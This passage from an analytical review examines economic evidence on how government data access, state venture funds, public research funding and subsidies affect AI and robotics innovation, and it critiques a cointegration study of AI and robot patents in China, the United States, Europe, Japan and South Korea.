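Companies that win police contracts may be growing quickly for other reasons, so the contract may not explain the whole increase of 5.8 commercial products. Because both groups won police contracts, those other reasons should largely cancel out in the bottom row. It shows an extra 1.9 commercial products (margin of error about 0.8 to 2.9), equal to 20.2% of what the companies had made before the contract.

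The main worry is that the companies that won data-rich contracts were already better. They were older on average and had more capital, $35 million compared with $20 million. But their output was not growing faster than that of the other companies before the contract. The result also held when Beraja and colleagues accounted for each company's age, funding and earlier output, and for the value of the contract. It held when they left out Beijing and Shanghai, and when they left out companies working for governments in their home province, where political connections would help most. This is good evidence that access to government data led these companies to develop more products.

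The effect looks small next to the whole industry, though. The 387 companies whose first police contract was data-rich would together have made about 720 extra commercial products (387 × the unrounded estimate of 1.86 per company). Companies with no government contracts registered about 38,000 products over the whole period, so the extra products equal less than 2% of that number. A minor app and a leading algorithm each count as one product, and the data may have helped the leading companies most. Still, the estimates do not show that police data explains most of China's success in face recognition.

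Beraja and colleagues caution that giving data to selected companies could discourage others from entering the market, which would slow the growth of the industry as a whole. This effect would not show up in a comparison between contract winners. They also note that government surveillance can violate privacy and civil liberties. They did not try to measure that harm, so they do not conclude that the policy was worthwhile.

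Beraja and colleagues also ask whether states that watch their citizens closely have an advantage in AI. Any such advantage probably depends on the kind of AI. Street video is useful for training face recognition software but not language models, which learn mostly from text that companies in many countries can collect. They suggest health records and satellite data as other cases where governments hold most of the useful data, and democracies hold plenty of both.

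### State venture capital

*Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Beraja, Peng and colleagues, 2024) estimates that Chinese guidance funds put $184 billion into AI firms. These funds often invest in other funds, so the researchers followed the money through up to four layers until they reached companies that make something. They found 9,623 AI companies that had received state money.

The $184 billion figure is based on a very wide definition of an AI company. A search of official business registrations for keywords that included "automation" and "big data" found 1.4 million such companies in China. A good part of the money must therefore have gone to companies that do little AI research.

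Private funds chose companies that had already made about three times as much software as those government funds chose. Output then grew faster at the government-funded companies, rising about 500% by the end of 2023, but the privately funded companies still had the higher total. The same increase is a larger percentage for a company that starts small. For example, a company that goes from 2 products to 12 grows by 500%, while one that goes from 6 to 30 grows by 400% but adds more than twice as many products.

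Both government and private investment went to 4,115 AI companies, and in about 71% of cases the government fund invested first. Private investors were more likely to follow when a government fund had bought shares in the company directly than when it had invested through another fund. This was especially true of companies that had produced little software. Beraja and colleagues think private investors learn something from an official's decision to back a particular company, perhaps that government policy will favour it.

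Government investment may be crowding in private money, but the order of investment does not prove it. Government funds are often told to support young companies, so they would tend to invest first even if private investors ignored their choices. Private investors may also follow because a company with political connections is likely to make money, whether or not it invents anything. Beraja and colleagues present their findings as descriptive. They warn of corruption and say nobody yet knows whether the resulting innovation justifies the cost.

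The best argument for these government funds may be that they reach places with little private investment. Private funds cluster in rich coastal provinces, and some poorer provinces have almost none. China restricts where people can settle, so an engineer in a poor province cannot always move to where the investors are. The geographic spread of government funds matches that of AI companies more closely, so they may reach some good companies that private investors would never see.

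### Defence research and crowding in

Economists have better evidence on public research funding in general than on public funding of AI research. In *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2019) studied 26 industries in OECD countries over 23 years, along with French firms from 1980 to 2015. They relied on changes in military budgets that follow wars and changes of government, which have little to do with a particular industry's prospects. For example, American military research spending rose sharply after the attacks of September 2001, with much of the new money going to aerospace companies and hardly any to textile companies.

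Moretti and colleagues predicted each industry's public funding from the national defence budget and the industry's usual share of it, then looked at what its companies spent on research the following year. Their preferred estimate is an elasticity of 0.518, which means 10% more public funding leads to about 5% more private research spending.

The amount of private money that each extra public dollar brings in depends on how much the government and companies were already spending. Suppose the government pays for $100 million of research in an industry and companies pay for $1,160 million. An extra $10 million of public money is a 10% increase, so companies spend 5.18% more, or $60 million. Each extra public dollar then brings in $6 of private money, which is what Moretti and colleagues report for the average in their OECD data. In American aerospace in 2002, the government paid for $4,306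 million and companies for $5,349 million. A 10% increase in public money would have been $431 million, and a 5.18% increase in private money would have been $277 million, or 64 cents for each extra public dollar.

ITIF's *Fact of the Week* (2021) puts the effect of American defence research at 52 cents per dollar. It seems to treat the elasticity of 0.518 as a sum of money, which would be correct only in an industry where companies and the government spent equal amounts.

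The estimated elasticity of 0.518 should not be applied to AI. American businesses reported spending $65 billion on AI research in 2023, while federal contracts and grants for AI averaged about $1.7 billion a year between 2013 and 2024. With those sums, the estimate would mean that one federal dollar brings in about $20 of private research. That is hard to believe, and it shows that the method exaggerates the effect of public money wherever the government's share of funding is very small.

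The effect is also less certain for individual companies than for industries. Among French firms, an extra euro of public money led the recipient to spend about €0.85 more of its own, but the margin of error runs from a slight fall to an increase of about €1.80. Moretti and colleagues suggest that the estimate for industries is larger because one company's research also helps others in its industry.

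Public money is most likely to crowd out private research when researchers are scarce, because it then raises their salaries without adding to the amount of research. In the OECD data, the number of research workers rose more than their pay, so industries were apparently able to find more people. AI may be different, because companies already compete for a small number of experienced researchers, and a large public project could easily take them from a private one.

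*The Returns to Government R&D* (Fieldhouse and Mertens, 2023), which covers a longer period, found that increases in the American defence research budget initially raised private research spending, but that the effect later reversed. It found little sign of lasting productivity gains within 15 years. Moretti and colleagues measured private spending only one year after the public money, so both results can be right if companies bring forward research they had planned to do later.

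### University and civilian research

Fieldhouse and Mertens found much larger benefits from civilian research. They studied the history of every major change since the Second World War in the research budgets of five American agencies, including NASA, the National Institutes of Health and the National Science Foundation. They then picked out the changes that were unexpected and did not simply respond to the state of the economy. Business productivity began to rise clearly about eight years after an increase in civilian research funding. Patents, new science doctorates and the number of researchers also increased.

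They estimate that civilian government research has returned between 140% and 210% a year. They value the stock of knowledge from past civilian research at about 3.9% of GDP, and estimate that increasing this stock by 1% raises output by about 0.06%. In a simplified version of the calculation, an economy that produces $10,000 has a stock worth $390. Adding 1% to the stock costs $3.90 and raises annual output by $6, a return of about 154%. The return is high because the stock is small compared with the economy that benefits from it.

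Private research spending rose only slightly after these increases, so most of the gain in productivity must have come from companies using public research rather than doing more research of their own. A government AI programme could likewise be very valuable without attracting much private money.

These estimates cover all of public science, which is useful because, as Clancy points out in *Government Funding for R&D and Productivity Growth*, results from one programme may not represent government research support in general. But the estimates come from one country, and most of the dollars in the civilian budget increases went to NASA. They also measure the productivity of the whole economy, so they cannot show how much public science contributed to AI.

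France provides a more direct test of what universities do for nearby companies. *From Public Labs to Private Firms* (2025), by Bergeaud, Guillouzouic and colleagues, studies the €1.5 billion that the French government awarded to 170 groups of academic laboratories in 2010 and 2011. It compares companies whose research was close to the funded laboratories' work with companies whose research was further from it. Each euro of academic funding led companies to spend about €0.81 more on research, and the average quality of their patents rose.

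An earlier version of *From Public Labs to Private Firms* examined how the benefits reached companies. They came mainly through research contracts with public laboratories, and less through people changing jobs. This supports the claim, central to the theory of innovation systems, that links between organisations affect how much they invent. However, the study compares French companies that were more and less exposed to the programme, so its estimate would miss any effect on the less exposed ones, such as researchers becoming harder to hire.

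### What happens when funding falls

Funding cuts offer another test of the same claims. In 2004 the American defence research agency DARPA cut its funding for computer science at universities from $214 million to $123 million, partly on the grounds that companies were paying for more university research. *Cutting the Innovation Engine*, by Babina, He and colleagues, begins with this example and then studies similar cuts across many fields. It uses records of everyone paid from research grants at 22 American universities between 2001 and 2017 to compare researchers whose narrow field had temporarily lost at least 40% of its federal funding with researchers whose fields had not.

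The affected researchers published about 15% less, and the lost papers tended to be more basic and more cited. The researchers were about 80% less likely to found a high-technology company but about twice as likely to be named on a patent. The extra patents had fewer citations and narrower uses, and companies were more likely to own them.

Babina and colleagues attribute this to private money replacing the lost federal funding. Private funding rose by 29% in fields where companies funded any research. Federal grants usually leave researchers free to publish their results or start a company with them, while corporate sponsors usually want to own the results. More than 40% of company-owned patents belonged to a company that was funding the researcher, compared with the 1.6% expected by chance.

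These cuts would look like a success if universities were judged by their patents. The finding may also help explain why American universities hold so few AI patents, since federal agencies fund most academic computer science and researchers with federal grants have less reason to file for patents. The publication result is less relevant to AI because it comes from PubMed, a database that mainly covers medicine and biology.

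Gross, Sampat and Zhang (2026), in *Retreating from Science*, studied a larger and more lasting cut. The US Defense Department was one of the main funders of university research until 1970, but that funding had fallen by nearly two-thirds by the mid-1970s. Universities then employed fewer scientists and trained fewer doctoral students. Many young scientists who had relied on military money moved to industry, and some began to patent more. Overall, though, innovation that drew on science seems to have declined in the technologies most affected, and the American lead in those fields narrowed.

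This seems to conflict with Fieldhouse and Mertens' finding that defence research does little for productivity. The results probably differ because most defence money pays companies to develop weapons, often in secret, whereas the funding that ended in the 1970s had paid for university science that others could use. The kind of research seems to matter more than which department pays for it.

### Subsidies and industrial policy

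Direct subsidies to companies have the weakest record. In *Does "Made in China 2025" Work for China?*, Branstetter and Li (2022) evaluated the industrial strategy, whose priorities included AI and robotics, by searching the annual reports of listed Chinese manufacturers from 2011 to 2018. According to SCCEI, they counted a company as part of the programme if its reports mentioned Made in China 2025, and used a narrower group that had also disclosed financial support from it. They then compared how these companies and others changed after the strategy began.

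Companies in the programme received more subsidies for innovation. In a later summary of the work, Branstetter and Li report that these companies also spent a larger share of their sales on research. But Branstetter and Li found little statistical evidence that the companies became more productive, patented more or earned higher profits.

This null result is informative but not conclusive. The data end three years after the strategy began, which is too early to see the results of long research projects. Companies also choose whether to mention a government programme, and those that do may be the ones most interested in subsidies. The sample leaves out private start-ups, which do much of the work on AI. Even so, research spending rose without visible results, which is what critics would predict if companies relabelled ordinary costs as research to please officials.

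*Picking Winners?* (2022), by Branstetter, Li and Ren, found little evidence that other Chinese subsidies made listed companies more productive, including subsidies meant for research. The paper classified by purpose the subsidies that companies disclosed, and compared them with each company's productivity. These subsidies grew from about $4 billion in 2007 to $29 billion in 2018. Officials may have been trying to protect jobs, in which case productivity is only a partial test of whether the subsidies achieved their aim.

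China has also named certain cities as pilot zones for AI. Researchers compare companies in each city before and after it becomes a zone, and use cities that are not yet zones to estimate what would have happened anyway. But the central government did not choose the cities at random. *Technological Transformation of Environmental Governance* reports that Beijing became the first zone in February 2019 and Shanghai the second in May. Both were already leading centres of AI and would probably have pulled further ahead of other cities even if they had not become zones.

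Much of the research on these zones also measures outcomes other than AI invention. *Artificial intelligence policy and the distortion of green innovation* uses data on listed companies from 2011 to 2023 to study a related group of zones for AI applications. It reports that companies there relied less on low-value environmental patents, which may be a real benefit but does not show whether the zones led anyone to invent more AI. Schindowski, Zenglein and Groenewegen-Lau (2026), in *Industrial Policy and Technology Linkages*, describe the systematic study of China's industrial policy as "still in its infancy".

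Japan's record depends on the type of support. *Growth, Economies of Scale, and Targeting in Japan* (Beason and Weinstein, 1996) examined loans, subsidies, tax relief and trade protection from 1955 to 1990, and found that slow-growing industries received a disproportionate share and that the support did not raise productivity. *When Do Research Consortia Work Well and Why?* (Branstetter and Sakakibara, 2002) found more encouraging results for the government's joint research projects, which worked best when they focused on basic research and their members did not compete closely in the same markets. This fits Hall and Soskice's explanation of why joint projects between direct competitors often failed in Japan.

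*Manufacturing Revolutions* (Lane, 2025) studies the South Korean government's drive to build up heavy industry and chemicals between 1973 and 1979. The chosen industries grew faster than other manufacturing, and the gains lasted after the programme ended. This is some of the best evidence for industrial policy, but it concerns production and exports at a time when South Korean companies were mostly adopting foreign technology. It provides little evidence about whether today's contest for Korean foundation models will produce new AI methods.

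European evidence suggests that subsidies increase research spending more in small companies than in large ones. Bronzini and Iachini (2014), in *Are Incentives for R&D Effective?*, studied a programme in northern Italy that awarded research subsidies to companies whose applications scored above a pass mark. They compared companies just above the mark with companies just below it, which should have been almost equally good. The subsidies did not significantly increase investment overall, but small companies did invest more. Large ones seem to have used the money for projects they would have carried out anyway. Small companies find it harder to borrow, so a grant is more likely to decide whether a project goes ahead. On this evidence, a European government would get more new AI research from a grant to a start-up than from the same grant to a large company such as Siemens.

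Tax relief is another alternative to grants. Moretti and colleagues calculated that the American research tax credit cost $11.3 billion a year and raised research spending by $14.2 billion. They estimated that the same sum in direct grants would raise it by $30.7 billion. They describe the calculation as rough, and it uses the same elasticity that gives implausible results for AI.

### From one country to a gap between countries

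Even a well-identified effect within one country may explain little of the difference between countries. Beraja and colleagues compared Chinese companies with one another, so their estimate leaves out the effect of anything that influences all of them equally, such as the size of the home market or the number of engineers. That makes the estimate more reliable, but those shared conditions could be the main reason China and Europe differ.

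To explain a gap between two countries, one needs to know how strong a policy's effect is, how much more of the policy one country has, and whether it would work equally well in both. Researchers have usually measured only the first. For example, American police forces also buy face recognition software, but Beraja and colleagues did not study whether the firms that supply them gain as much from the data as Chinese suppliers do.

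Moretti and colleagues estimate that French private research would rise by 10.3% if France raised its defence research to the American share of GDP, which is roughly double the French share. Businesses in the EU fund research worth about 1.2% of GDP, compared with about 2.4% in the United States. If the whole EU responded as they expect France to, business-funded research there would rise to about 1.3% of GDP, closing only a tenth of the gap. The same method predicts a rise of 72% for Germany, but Germany would have to increase its defence research about ninefold, and the data include no evidence on the effect of so large an increase.

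The benefits of public research also cross borders. Moretti and colleagues found that when one country's government spent more on research in an industry, companies in the same industry in similar countries spent more on it too. American funding for chemical research, for instance, would lead German chemical companies to do more research. A policy can therefore work well at home without much changing the gap between countries.

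By contrast, when companies in one country increased their own research spending, companies in technologically similar countries either did not respond or spent less, perhaps because they expected to lose the race. Public money that mainly helps particular companies get ahead might therefore widen the gap between countries, while public money for open science might narrow it. If that pattern holds for AI, American grants to universities help Chinese and European developers as well as American ones, while guidance funds and support for national champions are more likely to benefit only the country that pays for them.

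## Does AI invention carry over into robotics differently in each country?

Research in AI can help inventors in other industries, including robotics. A better vision system, for example, can help a robot find parts on a conveyor belt. If a country's institutions affect how easily such ideas spread, AI patents and robot patents should move together more closely in some countries than in others. Guidetti and colleagues tested this for the five economies and concluded that the link is strong in China and weak in the United States. Their evidence for a link in China is fairly good, but their evidence that the other economies lack one is much weaker.

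### How keywords separate two kinds of robot

Guidetti and colleagues used PATSTAT, the European Patent Office's worldwide patent database, to collect 257,680 patent families in core AI, 50,733 in traditional robots, which follow fixed rules, and 7,626 in AI-enhanced robots, which have AI functions built in. They dated each family by its application year and dropped 2019 because many of that year's applications had not yet reached the database, which left 39 annual counts for each technology, from 1980 to 2018. PATSTAT often lacks the applicant's country for Chinese, Japanese and South Korean patents, so they looked up the missing countries by hand.

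They identified core AI mainly through classification codes recommended by WIPO and the British patent office. The list is broader than the word "core" suggests, since it includes codes for adaptive cruise control, automatic parking and drones.

The search for robot patents used the phrases "industrial robot", "service robot", "social robot" and "robot system". A computer program then split each title and abstract into sentences and searched them for words connected with AI. Patents with at least one such word were classed as AI-enhanced robots and the rest as traditional robots. By this rule, 13% of robot patent families are AI-enhanced.

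A welding arm that repeats a programmed path would normally count as traditional. If the abstract mentions a neural network that corrects the path, the arm counts as AI-enhanced. The keywords also include "smart", "prediction" and "cloud", so an ordinary arm that sends its maintenance records to the cloud would also count as AI-enhanced. The program read only titles and abstracts, so it would miss an arm whose inventor mentions machine learning only in the full description. Guidetti and colleagues do not report an error rate, whereas Fang and colleagues tested their classifier on hand-labelled patents.

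The keyword "intelligent" could be especially misleading for China, where companies often use the word for ordinary automated equipment. If this usage became more common during the 2010s, the count of AI-enhanced robots would have risen even without any change in the robots.

Some inventions may also appear in both the AI and the robot counts, because the AI list includes a code for robot controllers based on neural networks or fuzzy logic. This overlap would make the two series move together even if no ideas spread from AI to robotics. These inventions make up at most 3% of the AI families, too few to explain the changes in the AI series, but they could be a large part of the much smaller robot series.

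### Cointegration

Patent counts in most fields have risen for decades, so a high correlation between two of them is weak evidence of a link. The usual remedy is to compare yearly changes instead of totals. *Cointegration and Error Correction Models*, a set of course notes, gives a worked example in which an apparent link between two trending series disappears after this step. But using yearly changes also discards information about the long run, which matters if AI inventions take years to reach robotics.

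Cointegration is a way to keep that information. Many economic series do not return to a fixed level, because each year's value starts from the last one and every shock has a permanent effect. Such a series has a unit root. Two series with unit roots are cointegrated if the gap between them, suitably scaled, returns to a steady level, so that they do not drift apart permanently.

The test that Guidetti and colleagues used has two steps. The first is a regression, which finds the straight line that best predicts one series from the other:

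robot patents = a + b × AI patents + gap

The second step is a unit-root test on the gaps, which statisticians call residuals:

change in gap = γ × last year's gap + random noise

If γ is clearly negative, a large gap between the two series tends to shrink the following year, so the series are cointegrated. If γ is close to zero, the gap has no tendency to shrink. The test statistic is the estimate of γ divided by its standard error, and more negative values are stronger evidence of cointegration.

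The table shows two imaginary countries with the same number of AI patents. In both, the best-fitting line is very close to one robot patent for every ten AI patents, so the gap is the number of robot patents above or below that level.

| Year | AI patents | Robot patents, country A | Gap, country A | Robot patents, country B | Gap, country B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 11 | +1 | 5 | −5 |
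| 2 | 140 | 13 | −1 | 12 | −2 |
| 3 | 160 | 16 | 0 | 18 | +2 |
| 4 | 220 | 23 | +1 | 27 | +5 |
| 5 | 240 | 23 | −1 | 29 | +5 |
| 6 | 300 | 31 | +1 | 32 | +2 |
| 7 | 320 | 31 | −1 | 30 | −2 |
| 8 | 380 | 38 | 0 | 33 | −5 |

In country A, robot patents never stay above or below the line for more than a year. The estimate of γ is −1.67 and its standard error is 0.25, for a test statistic of about −6.5. In country B, robot patents are above the line for four years and then below it, and the statistic is only −1.2 (−0.37 ÷ 0.32). AI patents still "explain" about 85% of the variation in country B's robot patents, because both series rise. Eight years would be far too few for a real test, but the calculation is the same with 39 years.

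### The results by country

Guidetti and colleagues ran the test on AI and AI-enhanced robots in each economy, first by filing authority and then by applicant country.

| Test statistic, AI and AI-enhanced robots | China | United States | European Union | Japan | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By filing authority | −5.069 | not significant | −2.578 | −3.599 | −0.648 |
| By applicant country | −4.710 | −0.792 | −1.965 | −1.922 | −1.584 |

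China is the only economy with a significant link between AI invention and robotics both by filing authority and by applicant. Japan has a significant link only by filing authority. The Japanese office also receives foreign companies' applications, so this link may partly reflect inventions made elsewhere.

The AI and AI-enhanced robot series were also each tested against traditional robots. In China, AI-enhanced robots are linked to traditional robots (−3.503 by filing authority and −8.199 by applicant), but AI is not. At European offices, AI and AI-enhanced robots are each linked to traditional robots. Among South Korean applicants, AI is linked to traditional robots.

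The applicant results do not fit the ranking in which Japan resembles China, South Korea is closer to the United States and Europe is in between. Japan's statistic is almost the same as Europe's and far from China's. None of the three European tests by applicant is significant, and neither are the American ones. South Korea has a link that the United States lacks. The applicant results therefore separate China from the other four economies but do not put those four in any clear order.

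### Stricter thresholds

A statistic is significant at the 5% level if a value that extreme would occur by chance only one time in twenty. A test on residuals needs a stricter threshold than a test on an ordinary series because the regression has already chosen the line that makes the gaps as small as possible, so even unrelated series leave gaps that look as if they tend to close. The econometricians Ericsson and MacKinnon note that every common test for cointegration needs its own thresholds, usually calculated by computer simulation.

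MacKinnon (2010), in *Critical Values for Cointegration Tests*, ran about 100 million simulations for each of 30 sample sizes and summarised the results in formulas. For two series and T usable years, the 5% threshold is:

−3.336 − 6.110/T − 6.823/T²

The 39 annual counts give 38 yearly changes, so the threshold is about −3.50.

| Significance level | Threshold for one ordinary series | Threshold for residuals from two series |
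|---|---|---|
| 10% | −2.61 | −3.16 |
| 5% | −2.94 | −3.50 |
| 1% | −3.62 | −4.20 |

Guidetti and colleagues seem to have used significance thresholds that are too lenient. Nearly all the stars in their tables fit the thresholds for one ordinary series rather than the stricter ones for residuals. For example, they give two stars, meaning 5%, to a statistic of −3.008, which would not reach even the 10% level for residuals.

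China's link between AI and AI-enhanced robots passes the stricter 1% threshold on both counts. Japan's link by filing authority narrowly passes at 5%. MacKinnon notes that the statistic also depends on which series goes on the left of the first equation, and recommends trying it both ways when a result is near the threshold. Guidetti and colleagues report only one version, so Japan's result could change if they swapped the series.

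Among the other pairs, the two European links with traditional robots are significant at the 1% level, and the South Korean link is significant at the 5% level. The American link between the two kinds of robot, by filing authority, falls to significance at the 10% level. The equivalent Chinese link (−3.503) is almost exactly at the 5% threshold and would miss it if the test lost one more year of data.

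MacKinnon also warns that these thresholds "may be quite misleading" for series that drift steadily upwards, as patent counts do. He suggests adding a time trend to the first equation, which moves the thresholds to about −4.04 at 5% and −4.76 at 1%. Adding the trend would also change the test statistics, so comparing the published statistics with the new thresholds is only a rough check. On that check, China's statistic still passes at 5%, but Japan's does not.

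Across all countries and technology classes, Guidetti and colleagues report 137 tests and mark 45 as significant at 5% or better. Under the stricter thresholds for residuals, 29 are still significant. If no series were linked, about seven tests would be significant at 5% by chance (137 × 0.05). Some of the links are therefore probably real, but a single result just past the threshold is weak evidence. China's two results are harder to dismiss, but they are not independent of each other because most applications in China come from Chinese applicants.

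### Results by technology class

Guidetti and colleagues repeated the tests within broad classes of technology. They could do this only by filing authority, because data on applicants' countries was missing too often. The table shows the statistics for AI and AI-enhanced robots.

| Technology class | China | United States | Europe | Japan | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human necessities, such as food and medicine | −1.463 | 0.453 | −0.438 | −2.681 | −1.431 |
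| Industrial operations and transport | −2.597 | −2.806 | −2.965 | −2.338 | −2.604 |
| Mechanical engineering | −4.839 | −2.981 | −2.268 | −5.234 | −2.560 |
| Physics, including computing | −3.079 | −1.405 | −0.666 | −1.861 | 0.826 |
| Electricity | −4.664 | −3.144 | −3.221 | −1.860 | −1.889 |
| New technologies | – | −1.527 | −4.559 | −2.595 | −1.946 |
| Classes that pass −3.50 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

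The United States has links in mechanical engineering and electricity by the original thresholds. Neither meets the stricter 10% threshold, though electricity comes very close. Other American links do meet the stricter threshold. In mechanical engineering, traditional robots are linked to both AI (−3.658) and AI-enhanced robots (−3.954), and the two kinds of robot are also linked in new technologies (−4.915). American robot invention is therefore more closely linked to AI than the national totals suggest.

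China's links between AI and AI-enhanced robots remain in mechanical engineering and electricity. This is odd because the main code for robots, covering mechanical manipulators, belongs to industrial operations, and most AI methods belong to physics. China's link does not pass the 5% threshold in either of those two classes. However, each test compares AI and robots within the same class, so none of them covers the most likely route, from an AI method classed under physics to a robot classed under industrial operations. The results show that the Chinese pattern is uneven, but they are not strong evidence against a national link.

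The discussion and the tables disagree in a few places. The discussion omits the American link in electricity, and it reports a European link in industrial operations as significant at 5%, while the table shows significance only at 10%. The discussion also treats Chinese AI and traditional robots in electricity as linked, but the table gives a positive statistic, 3.334, for that pair. The minus sign is probably missing, since only a negative statistic can indicate a link. Even −3.334 would not meet the stricter 5% threshold.

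### Links that contradict each other

China's results for the three technologies are inconsistent. If AI is cointegrated with AI-enhanced robots, and AI-enhanced robots with traditional ones, then AI must also be cointegrated with traditional robots. For example, suppose a country gets one AI-enhanced robot patent for every ten AI patents, and two traditional robot patents for every AI-enhanced one, with only temporary departures from these ratios. It must then get two traditional robot patents for every ten AI patents, again with only temporary departures.

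In China, the first two links appear but the third does not. The test statistics by applicant are −4.710, −8.199 and −0.806, respectively. The test may have missed the third link because the data cover so few years, or one of the first two may be a false positive. The published results are not enough to determine which explanation is correct, and Guidetti and colleagues do not discuss the problem.

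By the same logic, Europe looks more like China. When grouped by filing authority, European AI and AI-enhanced robots are each linked to traditional robots at the 1% level. They should therefore be linked to each other, although the direct test between them gives only −2.578. American mechanical engineering has the same pattern. The test may have missed at least some of the links outside China.

A standard way to address this is to test all three series together instead of in pairs. The statistician Søren Johansen developed one such method, which estimates how many separate long-run relations a group of series has. If the two Chinese links are real, the method should find two relations among the three technologies.

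### Very few robots before 2010

Almost nobody patented AI-enhanced robots before the early 2010s, so for most countries the series is close to zero for about thirty years and then climbs for eight. The fitted line depends mostly on those last few years, so the 39 annual counts provide much less information than a series of that length usually would.

The small sample also makes MacKinnon's thresholds less reliable. At this size, they are exact only if the random noise is normally distributed and has the same spread every year. A series that barely moves for three decades and then jumps by hundreds of patents a year does not meet that condition. Changes in the spread matter less in larger samples, but this one has only 38 yearly changes.

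Every country except the United States also has some years with no patents. Guidetti and colleagues allowed for this by adding a variable to the first equation that is 0 in years without patents and 1 in the others. This lets the fitted line sit at one level in the early years and another later, which shrinks the gaps between the line and the data. A link is then easier to find, and the usual thresholds do not correct for this. The American series needed no adjustment, so the test may have been slightly harder to pass for the United States than for China.

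The tests also require each series to have a unit root. Guidetti and colleagues report unit roots for the series by technology class, but not for each country's AI and robot counts. China's AI patents grew so fast after 2010 that even the yearly increases kept rising, and such a series may not meet the requirement.

These problems make the exact significance levels unreliable, so the difference between 5% and 1% means little, but they do not show that the Chinese link is false.

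### Structural breaks

A structural break is a date at which a series abruptly changes its behaviour. Guidetti and colleagues looked for breaks with the Bai–Perron method, which compares how well a single pattern fits the whole series with how well separate patterns fit the years before and after each possible date. A date counts as a break if the split improves the fit by more than chance would. Researchers can then search the shorter stretches for further breaks.

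Of the 35 break dates they list by technology class, 25 fall in 2010 or later, which supports their finding that something changed in AI and robotics around that time. They also argue that AI-enhanced robots followed the timing of AI, not of traditional robots. That is harder to support because their discussion assigns the dates to different technologies than their table does.

In the paper's discussion, the early breaks of 1988, 1991, 1997 and 1999 belong to traditional robots and reflect earlier waves of automation, but the table lists the same dates under core AI. If the table is correct, AI-enhanced robots have a break within a year of a traditional robot break in six of the seven classes, but within a year of a core AI break in only two, so the argument that they follow AI closely would fail. If the discussion is correct, AI-enhanced robots do follow AI closely, but they also share at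 least one break year with traditional robots in four classes.

A second table gives break dates by country, next to notable events from around the same time.

| | Core AI | AI-enhanced robots | Traditional robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 2015 | 2011, 2015 | 2011, 2015 |
| United States | 2000, 2015 | 2011, 2015 | 2011, 2015 |
| Europe | 2014 | 2010, 2015 | 2002, 2012 |
| Japan | 2011, 2015 | 2011, 2015 | 1984, 2011, 2015 |
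| South Korea | none listed | 2005, 2015 | 2004, 2008 |

In China and the United States, AI-enhanced robots and other robots have breaks in the same years. AI-enhanced robots therefore seem to have moved with the rest of robotics at least as much as with AI. The American break in AI, in 2000, is close to the 1999 dates in the table by class, which suggests that the table's headings are right and the discussion is wrong.

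Guidetti and colleagues chose the events listed beside these dates after finding the breaks, so the events explain little. Some could hardly have caused the breaks. OpenAI, for example, was founded in December 2015, too late to affect many of that year's patent applications. Only three or four years of data follow a break in 2015, so it could also be just a short burst of filing.

Breaks also make the cointegration tests less reliable, because the tests assume that the same line relates AI and robot patents from 1980 to 2018. If American inventors began to produce more robot patents for each AI patent after 2011, the data would stay far from the old line, and the test could miss a link that existed both before and after the change. Some versions of the test allow the line to shift, but they have stricter thresholds because a line that can shift fits the data more easily.

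### What a national link means

Guidetti and colleagues interpret cointegration among Chinese applicants as a sign that firms' research in AI and robotics is closely integrated. But they tested national totals, which don't show who worked with whom. The totals could rise together even if one set of Chinese companies filed all the AI patents and another filed all the robot patents. To show that the research is integrated, they would need to find the same inventors working in both fields, joint applications by AI and robot companies, or robot patents that cite AI patents.

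The published tables also contain only test statistics, not the estimates of b, the number of robot patents that go with each additional AI patent. Two countries could pass the test even if one produced ten times as many AI-enhanced robots from the same amount of AI. The statistics therefore cannot be used to rank countries by how much AI invention carries over into robotics.

A failed test also does not show that a link is absent, because a test with so few informative years will often miss a real one. Guidetti and colleagues also did not test whether the Chinese and American results differ by more than chance. A significant result in one country and an insignificant one in the other are not enough to show such a difference.

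The content of patents suggests that AI and robotics are close even in American data. Santarelli, Staccioli and Vivarelli studied applications at the US patent office from 2002 to 2019 and concluded that the two fields form a single body of knowledge. Their data include foreign companies that file in the United States, so the finding is not about American inventors alone. It is compatible with a weak link between the numbers of AI and robot patents, because inventors can use the same methods in both fields while AI patents grow much faster.

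### The journal version and patents since 2018

*Technological Forecasting and Social Change* published the study by Guidetti and colleagues in 2026. The published abstract still reports strong integration in China, weaker integration in the United States and "intermediate patterns" in Europe, Japan and South Korea. The statistics discussed above come from the earlier working paper and may differ from those in the journal.

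The larger limitation is that the data end in 2018, just as Chinese AI patenting was starting to grow rapidly. Fang and colleagues, who use a broader definition, count enough AI grants by the Chinese patent office in 2023 alone to equal 71% of the AI patent families that Guidetti and colleagues found worldwide over four decades. Whether patenting of AI-enhanced robots grew as fast is unclear, because Fang and colleagues do not identify robots and the more recent Nikkei ranking of physical AI patents combines AI and robotics.

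Newer data would test the link better than another set of thresholds. Researchers could use the line fitted to China's patents up to 2018 to predict later robot patents from later AI patents. If the link is real, the predictions should stay reasonably close. If AI patents have since grown much faster than robot patents, as they easily could have with the rise of language models, the earlier result probably reflected a few years in which both fields happened to be growing quickly.

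## Why the differences are hard to trace to a cause

Guidetti and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not identify causes, so even if newer patents confirm that AI and robotics are linked in China, researchers will still have to explain why. With only five economies to compare, almost anything peculiar to China could explain the link.

A false cause can easily fit a comparison of only five economies. Suppose a researcher lists 100 traits that have nothing to do with robots, and each economy has a 50% chance of having each trait. On average, about three traits (100 ÷ 32) will be present only in China, and about three more will be absent only from China. The researcher could not tell these six traits apart from the real cause by comparing the five economies.

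### What each explanation predicts

If states create the link by bringing AI firms and manufacturers together, it should appear in China, Japan and South Korea, whose governments have long done this. If private capital creates the link, it should appear in the United States and China, the two largest markets for AI investment in the 2010s. If AI goes into robots wherever factories want them, the link should appear everywhere except the United States, where manufacturing is a smaller share of the economy.

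Patent incentives would produce a link between AI and robot patents only in China, where subsidies and targets encouraged filing in many fields at once. Both kinds of patents could rise together even if no ideas passed between the two fields.

The table compares these simplified predictions with the links that Guidetti and colleagues found between AI and AI-enhanced robots among each economy's own applicants.

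| Explanation | China | United States | Europe | Japan | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State coordination | Link | None | None | Link | Link |
| Private capital | Link | Link | None | None | None |
| Industrial structure | Link | None | Link | Link | Link |
| Patent incentives | Link | None | None | None | None |
| Found | Link | None | None | None | None |

Of the four explanations, only patent incentives fit all five economies, but any other feature unique to China would fit equally well. All four predict a link in China, so the one clear positive result supports them all.

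The predictions are also easy to adjust. American investors may prefer software to factory equipment, and plentiful private capital would then weaken the link. Guidetti and colleagues expected little integration in the United States because start-ups, established companies and the government do not coordinate much there.

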